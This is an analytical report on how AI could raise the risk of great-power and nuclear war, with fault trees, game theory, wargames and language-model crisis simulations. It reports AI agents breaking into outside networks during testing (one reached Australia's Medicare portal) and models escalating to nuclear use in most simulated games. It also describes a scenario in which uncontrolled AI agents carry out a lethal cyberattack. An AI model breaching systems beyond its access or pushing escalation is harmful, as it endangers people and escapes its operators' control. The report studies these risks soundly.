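AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, could also trigger a crisis. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their software unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during internal testing. One of OpenAI's agents breached a foreign government's system, a data portal of Australia's Medicare health programme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September.

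Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister called the direct effects minor. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese military network, Beijing might have taken the break-in for an American attack, especially if it sees AI companies as part of American state power.

The belief about the ship's cargo was mistaken, but an intrusion by an AI agent really happens, so checking the evidence more carefully will confirm it. The victim misreads the intention behind the intrusion, and the people best placed to explain it are in the country under suspicion. Maas and colleagues warn that governments struggle to identify the source of a cyberattack quickly, and that a victim might mistake an attack on a system with both conventional and nuclear uses for an attack on its nuclear command.

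Their categories don't quite fit a breach by an AI agent. They use "catalytic" escalation only for a malicious third party setting two states against each other, and "accidental" escalation only for nuclear use without a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch. An AI agent can start a crisis without malice, and leaders can then respond deliberately.

In a fault tree, breaches by AI agents are a separate branch, so their hazard adds to that of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents run by companies in one great power break into a rival's sensitive systems ten times a year. The rival blames the first power's government in 20% of cases and responds with force in 5% of those, and 1% of those responses lead to war. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If the companies reported every breach within a day and the rival believed them, wrongful blame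 might fall to 2% of cases and the added hazard to 0.01 points.

The final shares could be lower still, since the great powers have spied on each other's networks for decades without going to war. The danger is greatest if a breach damages something or happens during a crisis. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could help, but only if companies tell their own governments promptly, because a three-month delay would make the channel useless in a crisis.

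### Do humans remain the main danger?

AI Frontiers argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon but is making humans more likely to start one. No country has data from a nuclear war to train a system on, and an enemy could try to fool any system with false inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

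The strongest argument that governments won't let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons seems to be political. Leaders rarely doubt their own judgement, and authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to share their most important power. In China, Xi Jinping holds launch authority as chairman of the Central Military Commission. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Experiments in which language models readily use nuclear weapons in simulated crises therefore test a degree of AI control that no government seems to want.

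The argument is less reassuring about information, because a president can keep sole authority over nuclear weapons even when AI has processed nearly everything the president reads. AI Frontiers accepts much of this. It warns that AI encourages arms races, helps governments deceive each other, and leaves leaders less time to decide. It adds that rival military AI systems will probably interact for the first time in a real confrontation, and nobody can predict how.

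On this view, humans would make the fatal decision, but AI could still contribute to it. If a leader launches because of a false report that AI produced, and would not have launched without it, the war counts towards AI's marginal contribution. A rule that keeps humans in charge of launches protects against one failure but leaves most branches of the fault tree unchanged.

How well human oversight protects against escalation depends on how far people trust automated advice, and the evidence on this is mixed. AI Frontiers reports that only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". But people who express distrust in a poll may still accept AI's answers when they are busy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems, among the main risks of AI even if it develops like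 an ordinary technology. Maas and colleagues add that extra automated safeguards can sometimes increase overall risk by making a system harder to understand or encouraging this bias.

The Cold War gives some support to trusting human judgement. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control, according to the National Security Archive. Yet officers often checked warnings against a second machine. In three of the four serious false alarms described in PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, they decided not to respond after satellites showed no sign of a launch. Their scepticism might have been much less useful without an independent source.

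The ship case also suggests that readers can't distrust a chatbot if they don't know it wrote the report. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving officers the same false report in two versions, one in the usual format and one that marks each AI-generated claim and links it to the original evidence. If far fewer officers acted on the marked version, armed forces would have an inexpensive way to reduce the share of false signals that lead to action.

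## How are deliberate and inadvertent war kept apart and added up?

An estimate of the total risk has to include both deliberate wars, such as preventive wars, and inadvertent ones, such as those started by false alarms. A model of one kind leaves out the other. Analysts usually estimate the two separately because they depend on different factors, peak at different times and have different remedies.

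If governments learned that AGI was twenty years further off than they had thought, preventive war would become less likely, but the danger from systems that militaries already use would hardly change. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could set off a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information in a crisis.

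The risks of preventive and inadvertent war can fall at different times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preventive war has a 1% chance a year during a three-year window around the arrival of AGI and no chance otherwise, while inadvertent war has a 0.2% chance every year. Over a decade that includes the window, the risks are about 3% and 2%. If the window opens in the sixth year, all the risk in the first five years comes from inadvertent war, and five-sixths of the risk in each of the next three comes from preventive war. The yearly risk of inadvertent war may also change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as knowledge and experience of the systems grow.

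Karl Mueller's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to avert a preventive attack on an AGI project. A state can harden or hide its facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to work, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival transparency or shared technology so that peace looks better than attacking. None of these would stop an AI system from mistaking a rocket for a missile. That takes testing, hotlines and agreed procedures for handling incidents.

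Some measures reduce the risk of both deliberate and inadvertent war. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident is dangerous when it frightens a leader into thinking that waiting is worse than attacking. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960), he therefore recommended nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, since they deter a planned war and also give leaders time to check an alarm. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents but still make accidental war less likely, because a government whose bombers are safe can wait. Similarly, hard-to-find submarines are probably a better investment than AI that detects missiles a few minutes sooner, because a leader with faster warning must still either fire on a possible false alarm or risk losing the weapons.

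### Six routes from AI to war

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examine a wider set of causes in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The last column of the table shows whether a government would start the war deliberately in each of their six routes.

| Route | How it could lead to war | Type |
|---|---|---|
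| Shift in the balance of power | AI makes a state stronger, and its leaders see a chance for aggression | Deliberate |
| Preventive war | A state attacks before its rival gains a large advantage | Deliberate |
| Cheaper aggression | AI lowers the human and material costs of fighting | Deliberate |
| Social upheaval | Leaders deflect anger at home by attacking abroad | Deliberate |
| Accidents | AI takes military action that nobody intended | Inadvertent |
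| Distorted decisions | AI gives leaders false or very hawkish advice | Either |

The researchers conclude that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk.

These restraints protect against some routes to war better than others. Nuclear deterrence is probably the main protection against a state that thinks AI would let it fight a war with few losses. Human oversight helps most with accidents, and much less when AI has misled the overseers.

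Preventive war is only one of the four deliberate routes. An estimate that adds only preventive war to inadvertent escalation leaves out wars of opportunity, in which AI makes a state confident rather than afraid.

Several unlikely routes can also add up to a substantial risk. If each of the six had a 1% chance of causing a great-power war over ten years, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such war would be 5.9%. That is more than the illustrative baseline of 4.9% for all causes without AI. The researchers' conclusion is compatible with a combined risk of 5.9% and with one a tenth as large.

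### A rule for the hard cases

Analysts need a rule for deciding whether a war is deliberate or inadvertent. One option is to look at the first large use of force between the two powers, such as a missile strike or the sinking of a warship. The war is deliberate if the government responsible meant to start a war, and inadvertent otherwise.

The rule classifies a war by whether the government intended it, because a government can use force on purpose without wanting a war. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship that a chatbot wrongly linked to a nuclear programme, a war that followed would have been inadvertent even though the boarding was deliberate.

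The rule works less well for covert sabotage. Suppose Chinese agents disable the cooling system at an American data centre to delay a training run, and cause a fire that kills thirty people. Washington fires missiles at a Chinese cyber unit, only to punish it, but Beijing fires back and the fighting spreads. Neither government meant to start a war, so the rule counts the war as inadvertent. But China acted because it feared American AGI, so the war's probability depends on variables used to model preventive war, such as when China expects AGI to arrive. Better missile warning would not have prevented this war, though reassuring Beijing might have.

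Cases like this could be more common than open preventive attacks, because the threat of punishment is less likely to deter sabotage that might stay covert, according to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

A false alarm is also hard to classify if leaders believe it because they already expected an attack. Suppose a report of incoming American missiles is 100 times as likely if the attack is real. If Beijing previously put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, the report raises its estimate to 9%. If a dispute over AGI had already raised that estimate to 5%, the same report raises it to 84%. The war requires both the faulty warning and the earlier fear of attack, which appear in different models.

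Under the rule, such a war is inadvertent if Beijing fires because it thinks American missiles are already in the air, since it then believes the war has begun. The war is deliberate if Beijing thinks the Americans are about to fire and wants to strike first. The classification therefore depends on what a few people believed for a few minutes, which historians may never learn. Schelling saw a further complication, which is that if both sides attack because each expects the other to, both are right.

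The third hard case is what Schelling (1980) called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still put pressure on a rival by creating a situation that might get out of hand. For example, Beijing might demand a halt to an American AI training run and put its forces on high alert, creating, say, a 2% chance of war each week, or 9.6% over five weeks. Under the rule, the war would count as inadvertent if it came, even though Beijing created the risk on purpose.

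Safety measures might not help much in this case. If better systems cut the weekly risk to 1%, Beijing could keep its forces on alert for ten weeks and run the same total risk. Some leaders would do that, because the risk makes the threat effective. Others would welcome the extra safety, especially if they had misjudged the danger.

The theory doesn't provide the 2%. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* notes that accounts of such threats did not specify precisely how things might get out of control. A fault tree could fill that gap by listing what might go wrong during the alert. AI might be one of those things, and also part of the threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. For example, a leader who had handed part of the response to a machine could find it harder to back down, so a rival would have more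 reason to believe the threat.

Asking whether a government meant to start a war, and whether the war would have happened without fear of a rival's future AI, is probably better than looking for a perfect rule. The answer to both questions is no for the sabotage war and for the war that begins with a false alarm and a dispute over AGI. If an ordinary radar error leads to war, the answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. The second question therefore separates unintended wars that reassurance could prevent from those that would take better equipment to prevent.

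### Adding the two risks

If deliberate war has a 3% chance over ten years and inadvertent war a 2% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 4.9%.

Adding the probabilities of deliberate and inadvertent war gives 5%. This double-counts futures that contain both kinds of war, but overstates the total by only 0.06 percentage points. If the figures instead refer to how the first war begins, no future falls into both categories and 5% is exactly right.

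Deliberate and inadvertent war are unlikely to be independent, because a crisis over Taiwan would make both more likely. In this invented example, such a crisis has a 10% chance of happening within the decade:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate war | 21% | 1% | 3% |
| Inadvertent war | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Either | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |

The overall risk is slightly lower than before, even though the separate risks are still 3% and 2%, because both routes to war now occur together in more futures and each of those futures counts only once. If the separate figures are right, the total must lie between 3% and 5%, however strongly the two risks are related.

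An analyst who forgot about the crisis and estimated the risks of deliberate and inadvertent war by imagining normal relations would get a total of 2% instead of 4.8%. The crisis also matters for policy, because preventing it would cut the total to 2%, as much as eliminating every deliberate war would.

Each kind of danger can also increase the other. If fear of a preventive attack made commanders more likely to believe false alarms, the risk of inadvertent war during the crisis might rise from 11% to 20%, which would bring the total to 5.5%. An analyst who had taken the 11% from a study of radar errors in calmer crises would miss this increase.

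Fear of attack can also build on itself. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) studied whether each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack, even between rational players. In a simple version, each government has a 2% chance of attacking for its own reasons, plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Each then ends up with a 4% chance. If each adds four-fifths instead of half, the chance rises to 10%. Small changes in how nervously governments react to each other could therefore matter more than their original reasons for attacking.

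### Wars counted twice or not at all

Mixed cases cause larger errors than the choice between adding and multiplying. Suppose purely deliberate wars have a 2.5% chance, purely inadvertent ones 1.5% and mixed ones 1%, with each future containing at most one war. The true total is 5%. One team models deliberate war and another models inadvertent war, and somebody adds their results:

| Who counts the mixed wars | Deliberate estimate | Inadvertent estimate | Sum |
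|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams | 3.5% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Only the first team | 3.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Neither team | 2.5% | 1.5% | 4% |

The formula for independent risks hardly helps in the first row. It gives 5.9%, removing less than a tenth of a percentage point when the real overlap is a whole point. The teams could avoid double counting by agreeing beforehand which team will count sabotage that gets out of hand and which will count false alarms that leaders believe because they fear AGI. Even an arbitrary division would work if both teams followed it.

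Near misses are easy to leave out of the total. Schelling thought that an accident which brought two powers to the brink of war might permanently change what they expected of each other. Both would be on high alert, each would be vulnerable if it stood down first, and each would have seen that the other was prepared to fight. If, for example, a near miss has a 20% chance of occurring and would raise the later risk of deliberate war from 3% to 8%, it adds one percentage point to the total risk. In a model of inadvertent war, the near miss would count as a success for the safeguards, and a model of preventive war might not include it at all. Schelling also thought such a scare might finally persuade the two sides to disarm, which could lower the risk.

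Even a correct total overstates AI's marginal contribution if it includes risk that would exist without AI. A preventive war over AGI could not happen without AI, but radar errors and mistakes by tired officers long predate it. If the 3% is all preventive war over AGI, and 1.5 points of the 2% inadvertent risk would exist anyway, AI adds about 3.4 percentage points rather than 4.9.

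## What can game theory, wargames and simulations add?

Most estimates of war risk include a guess about what governments would do. Delaney had to judge whether the US government would back down after sabotage, and Barrett and colleagues had to judge whether leaders would fire in response to a false warning. There are few historical cases of either. Analysts can instead model the choice as a game and solve it, simulate it many times on a computer, or ask people or language models to play the leaders.

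Solving a game-theoretic model shows when a choice benefits the player who makes it, and wargames with officials show what their choices depend on. Simulations and games between language models produce percentages, but analysts cannot use any of these directly as a probability of war.

### The AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies this idea to two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less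 than half, of being the one that builds AGI. If either accelerates, each country loses c because of the added danger.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%. The table shows what a country can expect when the danger is small and when it is larger.

| The country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 7.4 | 5.4 |
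| Baseline | Accelerate | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each gets 5 instead of 6. Abraham and colleagues show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side, 2.4 here, is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If c is larger than 2.4, the race becomes a coordination game. A country's best reply is then to hold back if its rival does, but still to accelerate if its rival accelerates, so either pattern can last.

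Even in the coordination game, a country has to trust its rival. When c is 3, holding back is the better choice only if the country thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to do the same (2.4 divided by 3). That threshold falls to 40% when c is 6. Inspections could give each country some of that confidence, and Abraham and colleagues think cooperation will need ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

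War enters this model only through c, which combines conflict between great powers with other dangers, such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI that nobody controls. An analyst therefore has to supply the risk of war as an input, but can also solve for the increase in risk at which mutual restraint becomes stable. If war were the only danger and reduced each country's payoff by 50, accelerating would have to raise the chance of war by at least 4.8 percentage points. Forecasters could then judge whether the true figure is above or below that.

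The model also assumes that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. If Washington thinks c is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 3, Washington accelerates whatever Beijing does. Beijing's best reply is then to accelerate too, so one country's alarm is not enough to stop the race.

Another assumption is that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. Suppose instead that a second racer raises c from 3 to 6. Joining the race would then have a payoff of 0, while holding back would still have a payoff of 0.6, so each country would hold back whatever the other did. Abraham and colleagues accept that such a change would alter the game. A second racer probably does add to the danger of war, because each hostile government then has more reason to fear the other.

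In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns in a round when both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example with c at 1, the term in square brackets is 1.4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least about 0.16 more per round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1.4. A government that expects AGI soon therefore needs a much larger gain per round from mutual restraint to keep holding back.

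### Sabotage and first strikes

In a June 2026 RAND paper, Root builds a sequence of games between the United States and China that includes direct attacks. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two economies would grow fastest if both countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance, whereas in this game both countries carry out the sabotage.

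Whether real governments could sabotage each other's AI projects depends on the method. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to missile strikes, but a weaker one to hacking or bribery, which could slow a project without destroying every site.

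Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

An invented example shows why the option of striking first is dangerous. Two states each get a payoff of 5 if both wait and 2 if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Neither state wants a war, but each does better to strike if it thinks the chance that the other will strike is more than one-third. If fear of a powerful future weapon lowers the payoff from waiting together from 5 to 4.5, that threshold falls to one-fifth.

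These thresholds and the two-period condition for preventive war can show that a small change in fear might matter a great deal, but they don't show how likely either government is to strike. Someone still has to estimate how afraid the governments are.

The two RAND models give different results for repeated interaction. In Root's sequence, repetition makes competition worse, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can support restraint if each country can punish the other for racing and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. An analyst therefore can't assume that years of dealing with each other will make the United States and China more restrained.

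The two models differ less in how they treat shared danger. Root's last game adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile for both countries. In either model, the Chinese warnings in 2026 about losing control of AI would favour restraint, provided Washington took the danger as seriously.

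### From one game to many runs

Nobody knows the true payoffs, so modellers can draw uncertain quantities at random, run the model thousands of times and count how often each outcome occurs. RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, simulates American and Chinese decisions under uncertainty about AI progress.

Suppose a simple simulation of this kind produces war only if one country opens a large lead in AI, its rival expects to be dominated, and the rival's response leads to fighting. If the chances of these steps are 40%, 40% and 5%, about 0.8% of runs end in war. As with a chain of estimated probabilities, that figure is only as accurate as the guesses behind it.

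The simulation is more useful for ranking causes. If the chance of a large lead could be from 30% to 50%, the risk of war ranges only from 0.6% to 1%. If the chance that the rival's response leads to fighting could be from 1% to 10%, the risk ranges from 0.16% to 1.6%. Research on the response would therefore improve this estimate most. But the ranking depends on these ranges, and an analyst who is overconfident about the lead will give it too narrow a range and wrongly rank it as unimportant.

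A larger simulation can also include feedback that is hard to put in a chain. For example, a country that falls behind might spend more on AI, steal its rival's model or attack, and each response would change the choices both countries face the following year.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, ten to sixteen people spend two hours making decisions as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and usually gets worse halfway through.

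*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Current or former government officials, including seven at the level of principal, filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One group consisted entirely of such officials, while another had only one.

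The players' response depended mainly on whom they blamed. They said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that the United States should in that case move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. In the second half of the exercise, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. By then, a government that had blamed China would have spent a week preparing to confront it.

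This supports giving wrongful blame its own branch in a fault tree but doesn't provide a probability for that branch. Researchers could get closer to one by asking players privately, before any discussion, how likely they think China is to be responsible and how sure they would need to be before mobilising. If most players would mobilise once they were 60% sure, China's denial would have to be fairly convincing to prevent a crisis.

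The players also responded more aggressively because they were uncertain about further attacks. They found some measures, though, that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Governments could prepare those measures before they know what kind of crisis they will face.

A second report titled *Infinite Potential*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers six runs of a scenario closer to preventive war. In it, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help.

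How seriously players considered measures that could destabilise relations with China depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Players who saw a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

These two concerns correspond to A − B and c in the prisoner's dilemma. The exercises therefore support the model's choice of variables but cast doubt on its assumption that everyone agrees on their size. The support is fairly weak, since analysts who already know the theory may apply it in the exercises.

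Every player in these exercises advised the American president and nobody played the Chinese government, so a recommendation to mobilise could not provoke a Chinese reply. The exercises are better at showing how a crisis might begin than whether it would become a war.

### Language models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play both sides of a nuclear crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

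The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

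At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

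Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, when simulated accidents made its nuclear-level actions more severe than it had chosen. The game's designer set the chance of such an accident at 5% to 15% for nuclear-level actions, and the opponent never learns that it was an accident. Running the same games without accidents would show how much difference they made.

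The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Gemini had taken the earlier restraint as a sign that GPT-5.2 was bluffing.

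A government that expects its rival to have AGI by a certain date faces something like a deadline, so its past caution might be a poor guide to how it would act. This is only a possibility, though. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them, including one in which each player learned that its opponent was preparing a nuclear first strike. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios can't be fully separated.

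The games most relevant to preventive war had one rising power and one declining power. Payne found reasoning about acting before the balance shifted in all of them, but there were fewer than nine such games, which limits their support for the theory. In one, Claude wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". A model that repeats its instructions gives little evidence of how a government would reason. A fairer test would run the same crisis with a stable balance of power and without that hint, then count how often preventive reasoning still appeared.

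### States, training texts or the rules of the game?

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In the power-transition scenarios, the declining state's instructions said that backing down would invite challenges around the world. In the first-strike scenario, players learned that hesitating would mean annihilation. The 95% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

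*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with a different result. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players avoided war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

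They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so the missing goal may not explain the whole difference. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying whether it receives a goal and whether it chooses from a menu. If escalation mostly disappeared without a goal, the earlier results would mainly reflect how the games were designed.

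Training texts are another possible explanation. League and Dawson cite the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that these texts contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. Models also apparently reproduce history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that does this could be especially misleading about AGI, because there has been no AGI crisis to reproduce and it might replay the Cold War instead.

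Later training with human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, may also affect how readily a model escalates. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports a wargame in which all five language models escalated. The one that escalated most was the only one not trained this way. Payne suspects that such training made GPT-5.2 cautious when it had no deadline, but can't prove it from outside OpenAI.

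The rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini reached threats of a strategic strike within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The evidence so far suggests that both the rules and the model affect the outcome, and that neither result necessarily applies to governments.

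Comparing language models with people helps show how far the models' decisions might be from human ones. *Human vs. machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), cited by Payne, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario affected them strongly. They also did not properly account for differences between opponents.

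If models recommend force more often than experts do, an analyst can't correct for this by scaling the models' answers down. If experts recommend force in 10% of cases and models in 30%, dividing by three reproduces the experts' rate for that scenario, but the ratio might be two or ten in the next one. Experts are also an imperfect substitute for leaders. League and Dawson point out that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action, which is much less common in reality.

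These experiments may be better evidence of what models would advise than of what states would do, which matters now that armed forces use language models. But a model trying to win a game as a head of state is in a different position from one that a cautious official asks for options. Officials can also reject a model's advice, so researchers need to study the official and the model together.

A model's forecast could also depend on the language of the question. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that when models are asked questions in the language of a country with strong control of the press, their answers are more favourable to that country's government. If this extends to military questions, officials in Beijing and Washington could ask the same model about a war over Taiwan in their own languages and get different forecasts. In Fearon's model,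 that would make a peaceful bargain harder to reach.

### Using the results in an estimate

Readers can easily mistake the share of games that end badly for the probability that a real crisis would. For example, multiplying Barrett and colleagues' 2% yearly chance of a US–Russia crisis by the 95% of Payne's games that involved nuclear use gives a 1.9% yearly risk of nuclear use, nearly four times the illustrative baseline for all great-power wars. But the Cuban missile crisis, on which the 2% is based, ended without nuclear use.

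A controlled comparison is more useful, because some of the game's biases may affect both groups being compared equally. Suppose 40 teams of officials play the same crisis, and half learn that their rival is months away from AGI. If eight of those 20 teams recommend an attack, and four of the other 20 do, the news seems to double the chance of an attack. An analyst could use that ratio to adjust one step in a chain.

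Forty groups are too few to rely on, however. The true difference could plausibly range from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of 48. With 160 groups and the same rates, the range would narrow to a rise of 6 to 34 points. RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots cover ten groups in total, and neither describes a controlled experiment of this kind.

Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, but, as League and Dawson point out, extra games don't remove a bias that is present in every one. It is probably best to use models to search through many possible changes, such as a deadline, a hotline or a visible lead in AI, and then test the few that seem to matter most in games with human players. The frequency of real crises would still have to come from history or forecasts, because every one of these games starts during a crisis.
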